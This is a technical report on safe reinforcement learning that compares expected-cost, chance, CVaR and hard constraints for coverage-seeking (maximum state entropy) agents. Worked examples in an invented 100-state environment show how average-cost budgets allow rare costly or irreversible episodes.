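# Expected-cost, chance, CVaR and hard safety constraints on agents that maximise state coverage

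## State coverage, safety costs and the distribution of episode cost

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, usually to collect as much as it can of a numerical reward supplied by a designer. A coverage-seeking agent instead tries to spread its visits over as many of the environment's states as possible, including dangerous ones. A position at the bottom of a stairwell counts as much as one in the middle of the room. Designers therefore add a safety constraint. It may limit the average cost of an episode, the probability of a bad episode, the average cost of the worst episodes or the cost of every episode, or it may forbid certain states outright. These constraints differ mostly in the rare events they still permit.

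### The decision process and its state entropy

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. More generally, a policy may also depend on everything that has happened so far. An episode is one run of the policy for a fixed number of steps T, after which the environment resets.

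The state occupancy of a policy is the share of time it spends in each state, averaged over steps and over episodes:

ρ(s) = (1/T) · Σₜ P(sₜ = s), with t running from 1 to T.

If ρ(s) = 0.02, the agent spends on average two steps in a hundred in state s. State entropy is the Shannon entropy of this distribution, here in nats, the unit that goes with the natural logarithm:

H(ρ) = −Σₛ ρ(s) ln ρ(s).

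The entropy of the agent's state distribution is zero when the agent spends all its time in one state. With N states, the maximum is ln N, which a policy reaches only by spending equal time in each.

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, proposed this quantity as an objective for an agent with no reward signal. Their version discounts later steps. Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, prefer the average over an endless run, because a discount factor imposes an artificial time scale on an agent that ought to visit distant states too. Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, use the plain average over a finite episode, as above. They pair it with an undiscounted cost because a constraint such as an electric vehicle's battery capacity limits actual energy use, not a discounted total. All the numbers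 below follow the same convention. When there are too many states to tabulate ρ, Yang and Spaan estimate the entropy from the distances between neighbouring samples.

An ordinary reward attaches a fixed number to each state, and the agent adds these numbers up. Entropy can be written as the average of −ln ρ(s), which works like a bonus for rarely visited states, but the bonus changes whenever the policy does. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, point out that this lack of additive structure rules out the usual methods based on the Bellman equation, which build the value of a state from the values of its successors. Safety costs are additive, so a constrained coverage problem combines a non-additive objective with additive costs.

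### Coverage before there is a task

Agents are usually trained for coverage before anyone has specified their task. Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli (2021), in *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate*, give a theoretical reason for doing so. If a later task will require the agent to reach a goal state that nobody yet knows, a policy with uniform occupancy is the starting point with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the smallest shortfall against the best policy under the least favourable goal. Such a policy also finds rewards that occur in only a few places. In their experiments, a standard learning algorithm did markedly better on several control tasks when it started from a coverage policy, and a simulated humanoid learned to crawl and stand during coverage training without any reward for either.

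A single coverage policy can also serve many tasks in the same environment, so the effort of training it is spread across all of them (*Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, 2026). *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (2026) names model learning and system identification (estimating a system's dynamics from its responses) as further uses.

Visiting states evenly does not guarantee that an agent learns how its environment works. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) contains a counterexample with three states. The agent begins in a start state, in one of two possible worlds, and does not know which. The action TEST always leads to one end state in the first world and to the other end state in the second. The action RANDOM leads to either end state with probability one half in both worlds. After the first move the state never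 changes. The policy with the highest state entropy must divide its visits evenly between the two end states, so it always chooses RANDOM and never finds out which world it is in, although taking TEST once would reveal it. The environment is artificial, but arguments for pretraining tend to treat even coverage and learning about the environment as the same thing, and the example shows that they can differ.

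Safety becomes a problem at the same early stage. Yang and Spaan give the example of a power network, where an agent that tries everything could cause a blackout. They also explain that a constraint suits this setting better than a penalty in the reward, because without a known task there is no natural reward to weigh the cost against. They therefore maximise H(ρ) while keeping the average cost of an episode within a limit.

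### Hazards, irreversible states and episode cost

A safety cost c(s, a) is a non-negative number that the designer assigns to undesirable states or actions. The simplest version is 1 for every step inside a hazard set, which is the set of states considered unsafe, and 0 for every step outside it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) mentions a robot at a disaster site as a typical use. Costs in simulated benchmarks are similar. In the tasks examined in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), a navigating robot incurs a cost for each kind of violation at each step, and a running robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit, over episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

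The episode cost is the sum of these charges over one episode:

C = Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ).

The episode cost C is random because the starting state can vary, the policy may choose its actions at random, and the environment may respond differently to the same action. The same policy can therefore have a low cost in one episode and a high cost in another. Each policy has a distribution of episode costs, and the mean E[C] is only one summary of it.

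Some hazards are also irreversible, meaning that the agent cannot leave them once it has entered. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, approached this through ergodicity. An MDP is ergodic if, from every state, some policy eventually reaches every other state. Informally, the agent can recover from any mistake. A crashed robot helicopter cannot take off again by itself, so learning to fly is not an ergodic problem. They objected that almost all exploration research assumed ergodicity and treated it as a harmless technicality, although it rarely holds in interesting practical cases.

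Later work on coverage has often kept the assumption. Mutti and colleagues require every policy to be ergodic and acknowledge that this excludes dangerous states. Adamczyk and colleagues make a similar assumption, that the dynamics are irreducible, and the absorbing cells in their grid-world experiments send the agent back to the start. Their convergence results hold under this assumption, but they give no assurance about environments where the agent can enter a state it cannot recover from, such as by falling off a cliff.

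Cost and irreversibility are separate properties. A cost of 1 per hazardous step measures how long the agent spent among hazards, but not whether it could have escaped them. Ten brief contacts with a hot surface and ten steps stuck at the bottom of a stairwell after a fall both give C = 10. A designer who considers the fall worse has to include that in the cost function or add a separate constraint.

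### Five limits

Each of the usual safety limits bounds some feature of the distribution of C or of the path through the states. Wachi and colleagues state most of these limits formally. The limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) follows Tetteh and Fleming's definition.

- Expected-cost budget: E[C] ≤ d. The average episode cost is at most d. An MDP with such a budget is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).
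- Chance constraint: P(the episode enters the hazard set) ≤ δ. At most a share δ of episodes touches a hazard. A variant bounds the probability that C exceeds a stated level.
- CVaR constraint: CVaR of C at level α ≤ a chosen limit. The worst α share of episodes, for instance the worst tenth, costs on average no more than that limit.
- Almost-sure budget: P(C ≤ Δ) = 1. No episode costs more than Δ, apart from events of probability zero.
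- State-wise hard constraint: P(the agent is in the hazard set at step t) = 0 for every t. The agent never enters a hazard.

### An environment with 100 states

A small environment invented for this report illustrates these definitions with exact numbers. It has 100 states, 10 of them hazardous. The agent can move from any state to any state in one step, and its first action chooses its starting state. An episode lasts 100 steps and each step in a hazardous state costs 1, so C lies between 0 and 100. The agent can leave every hazardous state, so a trap policy, which involves hazards it cannot leave, needs a small change to these rules.

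The spread policy starts in a random state and follows a fixed ring through all 100 states. In every episode it visits each state once and takes ten hazardous steps, so C is always 10.

The concentrated policy uses two rings, one through the 10 hazardous states and one through the 90 safe states. It starts in a random hazardous state with probability 1/10 and in a random safe state with probability 9/10, then stays on the same ring until the episode ends. One episode in ten therefore goes round the hazardous ring ten times, so every step is hazardous and C = 100. The other episodes visit no hazardous states and have C = 0. Neither policy needs memory, because every action after the first depends only on the current state.

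Under the spread policy every state has an occupancy of 1/100, because it takes one step in every hundred. Under the concentrated policy a given hazardous state takes 10 of the 100 steps, but only in one episode out of ten:

ρ(hazardous state) = 1/10 · 10/100 = 1/100.

A given safe state takes on average 100/90 steps, in nine episodes out of ten:

ρ(safe state) = 9/10 · (100/90)/100 = 1/100.

Both policies have uniform state occupancy, so each has a state entropy of −100 · (1/100) · ln(1/100) = ln 100 = 4.605 nats, the maximum for this environment. Their average costs are also equal, at 10 for the spread policy and 1/10 · 100 + 9/10 · 0 = 10 for the concentrated one. An agent that maximises state entropy therefore has no reason to prefer either policy, and neither does an overseer who looks only at average cost.

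The agreement in cost is no coincidence. When the cost depends only on the state,

E[C] = T · Σₛ ρ(s) c(s),

which makes the average cost a linear function of the occupancy, a property that Wolf and colleagues use when they write cost limits as constraints on occupancy. Policies with the same occupancy must have the same average cost, and in this environment uniform occupancy always costs 100 · 10 · 1/100 = 10. It does not help to check the steps one at a time. Because both policies begin at random, at every single step the agent is in any given state with probability 1/100, and the expected cost of that step is 0.1 under either policy.

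Many other policies lie between these two. For any distribution of C over the whole numbers from 0 to 100 with a mean of 10, a policy can draw C at the start of the episode, then spend C steps in randomly chosen hazardous states and the rest in randomly chosen safe ones, and its occupancy will be uniform. The standard deviation of C is zero for the spread policy, 3 for a policy that draws its next state at random at every step, and as large as a mean of 10 allows for the concentrated policy.

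Tetteh and Fleming illustrate the weakness of average cost with the same distribution as the concentrated policy's. Ninety episodes have cost 0 and ten have cost 100, so the mean is 10, well within a budget of 25. Their agents pursue a task reward, but in the two-ring example such a distribution is also compatible with perfect coverage.

Averaging over episodes hides the difference between the two policies. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024) states that a policy's occupancy is the average of the visit frequencies of its single episodes. Many different collections of episodes can share that average. Hazan and colleagues relied on this when they showed that policies without memory suffice for maximising state entropy, since they can match the occupancy of any policy with memory, though not always its distribution of episodes.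 Their algorithm returns a policy built like the concentrated one, in that it draws one policy from a list at the first step and follows it to the end. The algorithm trains each new policy in the list on a reward that favours the states the earlier ones neglected, so if those policies avoided the hazards, the next may well specialise in the hazards. Whether this happens depends on the environment, but the entropy objective does not prevent it.

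The policies score differently if the objective is the average entropy of single episodes, which Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022) propose in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*. In their example, an agent starts between two rooms with just enough steps to see both. The best policy without memory chooses a room at random each time the agent is in the middle, so some episodes cover one room twice and miss the other, although the average over many episodes is uniform. Under the single-episode objective, the spread policy still scores 4.605. The concentrated policy scores ln 10 = 2.303 in its hazardous episodes and 4.467 in its safe ones, where it visits 80 states once and 10 states twice, for an average of 4.250.

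The new objective thus favours the spread policy for its evenness, not its safety. A policy that cycled through ten harmless states in one episode out of ten, and through the remaining 90 states in the other nine, would lose exactly as much entropy. The objective is also harder to optimise. The best policy for it in general needs memory, and Mutti, De Santi and Restelli prove that finding this policy is NP-hard.

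## Expected-cost budgets and the rare episodes they allow

The spread and concentrated policies have the same average cost, so an expected-cost budget allows both or neither. Wachi and colleagues still count this constraint among the most popular in safe reinforcement learning. Much of its appeal is that a designer who knows the environment can compute the best policy under the budget exactly.

### Solving a constrained decision process

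Without a budget, a planner can find the best policy for an agent with an ordinary reward r(s, a) by backward induction, choosing the best action for the last step and then working back to the first. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) points out that this method fails once there is a budget. The best action in one state then depends on how much cost the policy incurs in all the others.

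The planner can solve for occupancies instead. Let qₜ(s, a) be the probability that the agent is in state s at step t and takes action a there, and let μ(s) be the probability that an episode starts in s. The planner chooses non-negative numbers qₜ(s, a) that maximise

Σₜ Σₛ,ₐ qₜ(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to these conditions:

- Σₐ q₁(s, a) = μ(s) for every state s
- Σₐ qₜ₊₁(s′, a) = Σₛ,ₐ qₜ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a) for every state s′ and every step t before the last
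- Σₜ Σₛ,ₐ qₜ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d

The equations keep the occupancies consistent with the starting states and the dynamics, and the inequality is the budget. The objective and constraints are linear in the unknowns, so this is a linear programme, which standard software solves. In state s at step t, the resulting policy takes action a with probability qₜ(s, a) / Σᵦ qₜ(s, b), where b runs over all actions. For a coverage-seeking agent, the state entropy H(ρ) replaces the sum of rewards as the objective, and the constraints stay the same. Entropy is a concave function of the occupancies, so the problem is still convex.

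The optimal policy may have to choose at random. Suppose a delivery robot can take a safe route, with reward 1 and no cost, or a short cut through a hazardous area, with reward 2 and cost 100. The budget is an expected cost of 10 per episode. If the robot always takes the same route, it must take the safe one, and its reward is 1. If it takes the short cut with probability 0.1, its expected cost is exactly 10 and its expected reward is 1.1, the highest the budget allows, but the cost of each episode with the short cut is ten times the budget.

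Such mixtures are typical of optimal solutions. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) proves a version of this for long-run average costs, in environments where the agent can get from any state to any other. An optimal policy there needs only one random draw, at the start, to choose a deterministic policy that the agent then follows permanently. The draw needs at most one more deterministic policy than there are independent binding constraints, so two are enough for a single budget. When the optimum needs two, one costs less than the budget and the other costs more.

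Expected costs also suit learning algorithms that do not know the environment. Wachi and colleagues attribute this to expected cost having the same additive form as expected reward. An algorithm can subtract a multiplier λ ≥ 0 times the cost from the reward, train the agent on the difference with ordinary methods, and adjust λ until the average cost fits the budget. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, describe the multiplier as a price. For the delivery robot the right multiplier is 0.01, which makes the short cut worth 2 − 0.01 · 100 = 1, the same as the safe route. The robot then has no preference between never entering the hazardous area and entering it every time, so only the budget determines how often it does so.

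### When simple policies suffice

Textbooks often add that stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, are enough. Whether this is true depends on how costs are added up. It holds for discounted sums over an endless run, the case that *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) treats, following Altman's 1999 monograph on CMDPs. For long-run averages, *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) gives the result for unichain environments, in which any fixed policy leaves the agent only one group of states to settle in. In other environments, such as those with several separate traps, there may be no stationary policy that is even nearly optimal under a limit on expected average cost, as Ross and Varadarajan note in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*. In episodes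 of fixed length, the policy generally needs to know the step number as well.

A theorem in Kallenberg's *Finite State and Action MDPs* shows that for any random mixture of policies, there is a single policy, depending only on the current state and the step number, that gives each state-action pair the same probability as the mixture does at every step. The two therefore have the same average cost and state entropy, although their distributions of cost over episodes may differ, as with the memoryless policies of Hazan and colleagues.

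### Markov's inequality

A budget does put some limit on bad episodes. Since C is never negative, episodes that cost at least M contribute at least M · P(C ≥ M) to the average, so M · P(C ≥ M) ≤ E[C] ≤ d. Dividing by M gives Markov's inequality:

P(C ≥ M) ≤ d/M.

In the environment with 100 states and a budget of 10, at most half of all episodes can cost 20 or more, at most a fifth can cost 50 or more, and at most a tenth can cost 100. The budget alone doesn't guarantee tighter limits, because a policy whose episodes cost M with probability d/M and zero otherwise reaches the limit exactly. The concentrated policy does this at M = 100, and so does the delivery robot, although its designer only wanted the highest reward.

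Perfect coverage does not tighten the bound from Markov's inequality, because uniform state occupancy fixes only the mean of the episode cost C. For every whole number M from 10 to 100, some policy with maximum entropy makes episodes of cost M as frequent as the bound allows.

If costs are unbounded, an expected-cost budget doesn't limit how costly the worst episode can be. *BCPPO* (2026) gives the example of a policy with zero cost in 95% of its runs and cost L in the rest, which meets the budget as long as 0.05L is within it. A budget of 25 therefore allows a cost of 500 in one run out of twenty, or 25,000 in one run out of a thousand, if the other runs have zero cost. *SteinGate* (2026) describes this general pattern as balancing rare catastrophic failures against a large number of safe runs. Tetteh and Fleming look for it in trained agents by measuring the worst tenth of the agents' episodes.

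A designer can also use the inequality to choose the cost of a particular catastrophe. Under a budget of 25, a cost of 25,000 is enough to keep its probability below one in a thousand. This works in theory, but the agent's average cost then depends on an event that almost never appears in the data. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that the expected cost can only be estimated, and its experiments average over a finite number of evaluation runs. If a catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of occurring in each run, about 90% of 100-run batches will not contain it (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). The measured average would then be far below the true one, and the designer would have no warning.

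### Average damage and certain damage

The size of the tail also depends on which of several equally good policies the agent learns. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an environment that has one decision between two actions. Going left earns one unit of reward, causes one unit of damage and returns the agent to the same decision. Going right ends the episode. The agent therefore maximises its reward by going left as often as the safety limit allows.

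Under the limit that damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so each episode has exactly 5 units of damage. Under the limit that damage may not exceed c on average, they consider a stationary policy that goes left with the same probability p every time. The number of left moves before the first right move then has a geometric distribution, with

P(damage ≥ k) = pᵏ and mean p/(1 − p).

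Setting the mean equal to c gives p = c/(1 + c). With c = 5, the agent goes left with probability 5/6. Its average damage and average reward are both 5, as they are for the policy that stops after five, but individual episodes vary widely. A sixth have no damage, about a third have damage above 5, since (5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.335, and about 2.6% reach 20. Markov's inequality would allow up to 25% to reach 20, so this tail is much lighter than the worst the budget permits. Castellano and colleagues still conclude that a policy that is optimal under an average limit can be very unsafe in use.

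Going left exactly five times also meets an average limit of 5 and earns the same reward, so both policies are optimal under that limit. An agent that counts its left moves can stop at five, whereas a stationary agent chooses with the same probabilities however much damage it has already done. A stationary agent that had to guarantee at most 5 units of damage could never go left. Results showing that stationary policies suffice under an average limit therefore encourage designers to use agents without the memory that would make the damage predictable.

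In a second version, going left causes damage only 60% of the time. The policy with the guarantee goes left until it has taken five units of damage, so it always earns at least 5. The stationary policy with an average damage of 5 goes left with probability 5/5.6 ≈ 0.893. Both earn 8.33 on average, but the stationary policy earns less than 5 in about 43% of episodes.

### Costs for which the average is the right measure

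Whether the variation matters depends on the kind of damage. Suppose each unit is a scratch that costs a fixed sum to repair, and a company runs 1,000 episodes. Under the stationary policy, the damage in one episode has a standard deviation of about 5.5. The total over all episodes averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of about 173, or 3.5%. A company that pays the repair bill at the end of the year has little reason to care how the scratches were distributed across episodes, and a constraint on single episodes could make it give up reward for no benefit.

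This defence applies to electricity bills, tyre wear and many other operating costs. It requires the costs to be additive, so that ten units in one episode are as bad as one unit in each of ten episodes. It also requires enough further episodes for the good ones to offset the bad, so a bad episode must not prevent later ones.

The same physical quantity can meet these conditions in one setting and fail them in another. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an electric car whose energy use before it reaches a charger must stay below what its battery holds. An average limit suits the owner's electricity bill but not the battery, because energy saved on Monday's trip doesn't help if the car runs out of charge on Tuesday's. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005) use two limits in a similar situation, where a radio transmitter minimises delay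 subject to limits on its average and peak power.

### Branches the agent rarely reaches

An expected-cost budget also averages over situations that cannot occur in the same run. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) shows that this can make an agent behave strangely even when it follows the optimal policy. In Haviv's example, which Chong and colleagues analyse in detail, the agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average. With probability one half, it enters a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever it does. Otherwise it chooses between two options. One gives a reward of 20 per step with 10% of the time in bad states, and the other gives a reward of 10 per step with less time in bad states.

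The higher-reward option gives an overall average of 0.5 · (20% + 10%) = 15%, which is over the limit, so the agent must refuse it. If the agent had started at the decision, it could have accepted. So it gives up reward because of a misfortune that it already knows did not happen.

Chong and colleagues add an example where the error goes the other way, which matters more for safety. A person may be broke at most 30% of the time on average. With a small probability ε, the person wins the lottery and can then save the money or squander it. Without a win, the person is broke 20% of the time if careful and 40% if they buy a yacht, so the limit rules out the yacht. But being careful leaves some of the allowance unused. If ε = 0.01, a winner who squandered everything and stayed broke for ever would raise the overall average only to 0.01 · 100% + 0.99 · 20% = 20.8%. Chong and colleagues calculate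 that for any ε below 1/11, the optimal policy squanders the money, because winning is too unlikely for the limit to affect what the winner does.

If a door to a hazardous wing is open in one episode out of a hundred, a robot that spends all 100 steps of that episode among the hazards, at a cost of 1 per step, adds only 1 to its average cost per episode. A coverage-seeking agent has a particular reason to do this because the entropy objective favours states it seldom visits.

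Haviv proposed requiring the limit to hold in every run, which prevents the lottery winner from squandering the money. But no policy can meet this requirement in his own example, because chance alone may send the agent to the region with 20%. Chong and colleagues therefore recommend setting separate limits for the branches that depend on the agent's decisions, and none for those it cannot influence.

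### The trap policy and the counting of costs

When hazards are irreversible, we can no longer assume that good episodes can offset bad ones. Suppose the 10 hazardous states of the running example are traps, which the agent can enter from anywhere but never leave. Each step inside a trap still costs 1. The trap policy visits each of the 90 safe states once, enters a randomly chosen trap at step 91 and stays there until step 100.

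The agent spends one step in a hundred in each safe state and, in one episode out of ten, ten steps in a given trap, as it does in a given hazardous state under the concentrated policy. Occupancy is therefore uniform, state entropy is again 4.605 nats and the cost is 10 in every episode. The trap policy matches the spread policy on all these measures, and C does not vary under either. Yet every episode under the trap policy ends in a state from which the agent cannot recover. A reset hides this in training, but a real robot would be lost on its first run.

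An early-entry policy enters a random trap at step 1 in one episode out of ten and visits only the safe states, evenly, in the other nine. Its occupancy is uniform and its average cost is also 10, but it loses the robot in only 10% of episodes. Because cost is counted by the step, entering a trap late adds little to it. An agent that enters at step 100 incurs a cost of just 1, so any budget of 1 or more allows it to end every episode this way. Under a budget of exactly 1, the highest possible entropy is 4.534 nats, compared with ln 90 = 4.500 for an agent that never enters a trap. An agent can reach this maximum by entering a trap at the last step of every episode.

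Other ways of counting give different results for the same two policies:

| | Trap policy | Early-entry policy |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that end in a trap | 100% | 10% |
| Average cost, 1 per step in a trap | 10 | 10 |
| Average cost, 1 per step, discounted by 0.99 | 3.83 | 6.28 |
| Average cost, 1 at entry, episode ends | 1 | 0.1 |

The last row describes environments in which entering a hazard incurs a cost of 1 and ends the episode. The average cost is then the probability of entry, and it ranks the two policies correctly. But it can never exceed 1, so if a designer makes episodes end this way and keeps a budget of 25, which might be sensible for costs counted per step, the constraint has no effect. With a budget below 1, the expected-cost limit becomes a limit on how often the agent enters a hazard.

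Discounting ranks the two policies in the wrong order. It multiplies a cost at step t by γᵗ, where γ is a number slightly below 1, so the policy that always ends in a trap gets a lower expected cost than the one that does so in a tenth of episodes. Wachi and colleagues include such a discount in their formal definition of the expected-cost constraint, although they note that the main ideas extend to undiscounted costs. The effect is large over long runs. With γ = 0.99, a cost at step 500 has a weight of 0.0066, so an agent that falls into a trap at that step and stays there forever accumulates a discounted cost of 0.66, which is less than the cost of a single harmless contact at the first step.

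The long-run average cost per step has the opposite weakness. Kallenberg points out that it ignores whatever happens in a finite number of periods. A robot could touch a hot surface a thousand times in its first hour, never touch it again, and have a long-run average cost of zero. An agent in a trap, however, incurs a cost of 1 at every step from then on, so its long-run average is 1 however late it fell in. If traps are the only hazards, the expected long-run average equals the probability that the agent ever enters one, and a limit of 0.1 means that at most a tenth of runs end in a trap.

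## Why an entropy-maximising agent spends its cost budget

An expected-cost budget is only an upper limit, and some agents stay well below it. If the delivery robot's safe route also gave the highest reward, the robot would never enter the hazardous area, however large its budget. A coverage-seeking agent nearly always has a reason to use its budget, because hazardous states count towards coverage like any others. In the 100-state environment, this incentive has an exact formula.

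### The best occupancy under a cap

Let b be the hazard share, meaning the total occupancy of the 10 hazardous states. The average cost of a 100-step episode is then 100b, so a budget of 1 is the same as a cap of 0.01 on b. For a given b, entropy is highest when the agent divides its hazardous time evenly among the 10 hazardous states and the rest of its time evenly among the 90 safe ones. Each hazardous state then has occupancy b/10 and each safe state (1 − b)/90, which gives

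H(b) = −b ln(b/10) − (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/90).

Differentiating with respect to b gives the marginal entropy of hazard time:

H′(b) = ln[(1 − b) · 10 / (b · 90)].

The fraction inside the logarithm is the occupancy of a safe state divided by that of a hazardous state. More time in hazardous states raises the entropy as long as the agent visits each hazardous state less often than each safe one. Occupancy becomes uniform at b = 0.10, so for any cap below 0.10 the best policy uses the whole cap.

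| Cap on hazard share b | Average cost per episode | Highest entropy (nats) | Marginal entropy H′(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.500 | unbounded |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 4.501 | 7.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 4.506 | 4.71 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 4.534 | 2.40 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 4.588 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 4.605 | 0 |

The marginal entropy is highest where the cap is tightest. At b = 0.01 it is ln 11 = 2.40. This is also the cap's Lagrange multiplier, the penalty per unit of hazard share at which the agent would choose exactly this share without the cap. Per unit of episode cost, the multiplier is 0.024. It grows without bound as b falls towards zero, because the bonus −ln ρ(s) has no upper limit for a state that the agent almost never visits.

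Closing off the hazards completely would lower the maximum entropy by only 0.105 nats. A policy with entropy H covers as much as one that visits e^H states equally often, which is 90 states with no hazard time, about 93 under a budget of 1, and 100 with no cap. But the agent has no other use for the budget, so even a small gain makes it spend all of it. Caps of 0.10 or more have no effect here, and neither would a budget of 25.

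### Why a finite penalty never removes the visits

Instead of a cap, a designer can subtract a penalty κ per unit of hazard share and let the agent maximise H(b) − κb. Setting H′(b) = κ gives

b = 1/(1 + 9e^κ).

At this optimum, the agent visits each hazardous state e^−κ times as often as each safe one. With κ = 5, the hazard share is about 0.00075, or one hazardous step in every 13 episodes. With κ = 10, the agent takes one hazardous step in about 2,000 episodes, and no finite penalty reduces the share to zero.

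An ordinary reward maximiser in a finite model, by contrast, incurs no expected cost if the penalty is large enough and a zero-cost policy exists. At least one of its best policies is always deterministic. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so those with positive expected cost share a positive minimum, and a large enough penalty makes every costly policy worse than the zero-cost one. For the delivery robot, a penalty of 0.011 per unit of cost is enough, because the short cut is then worth 2 − 1.1 = 0.9, compared with 1 for the safe route.

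In practice, the difference matters less as the penalty grows. With κ = 20, the hazard share is about 2 in 10 billion, which few designers would worry about. The difference matters more when the penalty is moderate or the limit is exactly zero. It also matters for the pattern of visits, because the entropy and penalty are the same whether a share of 0.00075 comes from one isolated hazardous step in every 13 episodes or from one episode in 1,337 that spends all 100 steps among the hazards.

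The unbounded slope causes trouble for algorithms as well. Hazan and colleagues replace the entropy with a smoothed version,

H_σ(ρ) = −Σₛ ρ(s) ln(ρ(s) + σ),

where σ is a small positive number. The reason they give is that entropy is not smooth, in the technical sense that its slope can change arbitrarily fast. They do not name the unbounded slope itself as the reason, although their convergence theorem also requires a bounded slope, and entropy fails both conditions in the same place, at states with almost no visits.

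With smoothed entropy, a finite penalty is enough to make the agent avoid hazardous states completely. Hazan and colleagues' setting gives σ = 0.00005 for 100 states and an accuracy of 0.1 nats. When the agent covers only the safe states, the slope of the smoothed entropy is −ln σ ≈ 9.90 at an unvisited hazardous state and about 3.50 at a safe one. Complete avoidance is therefore optimal when the penalty exceeds the difference, about 6.4 per unit of hazard share. Under the true entropy, the same penalty leaves a hazard share of about 0.00018.

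Their algorithm draws one policy from a list at the start of each episode, which also determines how the agent's hazard time is spread across episodes in this environment. The algorithm trains each new policy on a reward taken from the slope of the smoothed entropy. The best policy for a fixed reward goes to the most rewarding state and stays there, so every policy on the list except the arbitrary first one is either wholly safe or wholly hazardous. Each of its episodes therefore has a cost of either 0 or 100, as under the concentrated policy. At the accuracy above, the theorem gives a newly added policy only a 0.00000025 probability of being drawn, or one episode in four million.

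### Movement limits and traps

So far the agent could reach any state from any other in one step, but the main conclusion also holds in environments with walls and corridors. Suppose the agent follows the best policy that avoids the hazards, except in a small fraction ε of episodes, when it follows any policy that reaches them. The occupancy of this mixture is the weighted average of the two policies' occupancies, so each newly visited state contributes an amount of entropy proportional to ε ln(1/ε). The entropy lost by visiting other states less often is at most proportional to ε, and so is any penalty, so the gain is larger for small enough ε. Complete avoidance is therefore never optimal under a finite penalty if some policy can reach a hazard.

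The budget result also holds here. Mixing policies averages both their costs and the occupancies that determine entropy, so the highest attainable entropy is a concave function of the budget. It rises until the budget reaches the lowest average cost at which the agent can achieve the unconstrained optimum, and the agent uses all of any smaller budget. Movement limits change where that point lies and how much entropy each hazardous step adds.

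Limits on movement between states can make hazardous steps far more valuable. Suppose a building has 50 safe states on one side of a hazardous doorway and 49 on the other, and the agent starts on the side with 50. If it never crosses, its entropy is at most ln 50 = 3.912. If it crosses once per 100-step episode, it can visit all 100 states, including the doorway, once each and reach ln 100 = 4.605. One hazardous step per episode therefore adds 0.693 nats, about 20 times as much as the same budget adds when the agent can move freely.

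Traps leave the entropy formula unchanged in 100-step episodes, because the agent can spend its hazard time at the end of the episode. But as with the trap and early-entry policies, the same share of time in hazards can mean very different losses. At a penalty of 5, an agent that enters traps only at the last step ends 7.5% of its episodes in a trap, compared with about 0.075% for an agent that enters at the first step.

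### Entropy across episodes and within one

State entropy depends only on average occupancy, so hazard states add just as much to it when the agent visits them in only a few episodes. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli's objective, which averages the entropy of single episodes, removes part of the incentive to visit hazards this way. Under that objective, the spread policy scores 4.605 and the concentrated policy 4.250, as calculated earlier.

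An episode in which the agent visits only the 90 safe states, ten of them twice, scores 4.467. The concentrated policy therefore scores worse than never entering a hazard, although it is perfect by the entropy of the average. An episode spent repeating ten hazardous states has poor coverage, and coverage in other episodes cannot make up for it.

Each new hazardous state the agent visits, up to ten per episode, still adds 0.0139 nats to the episode's entropy because it replaces a second visit to a safe state. Under a budget of 1, the agent scores 4.480 whether it takes one hazardous step in every episode or ten in every tenth episode. Either way it uses the whole budget, but an optimal episode never costs more than 10, whereas maximising the entropy of the average allows episodes that cost 100.

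The penalty needed to keep this agent out of the hazards entirely is also finite. Anything above 0.0139 per hazardous step, or 1.39 per unit of hazard share, is enough. A visit lasts at least one step, so a 100-step episode cannot produce the very small hazard shares at which marginal entropy is enormous. The required penalty rises with episode length, reaching about 5.7 per unit of hazard share for 10,000 steps and the same 100 states.

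With traps, the single-episode objective can favour a policy that loses the robot in every episode over one that loses it in 1% of episodes. Entering a trap at the last step adds one new state to the episode, so doing this in every episode scores 4.480 at an average cost of 1. Entering at the first step in one episode out of a hundred has the same average cost but scores only 4.422, because the trapped episodes cover a single state and have zero entropy. Measuring coverage within an episode limits repeated exposure to hazards but does not protect against a single irreversible step.

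### Estimating entropy from neighbouring samples

In a continuous state space, an agent almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so counting visits does not work. The usual solution is to estimate entropy from the distances between sampled states, as Mutti and colleagues do in their MEPOL algorithm. Larger distances mean the agent has spread out more.

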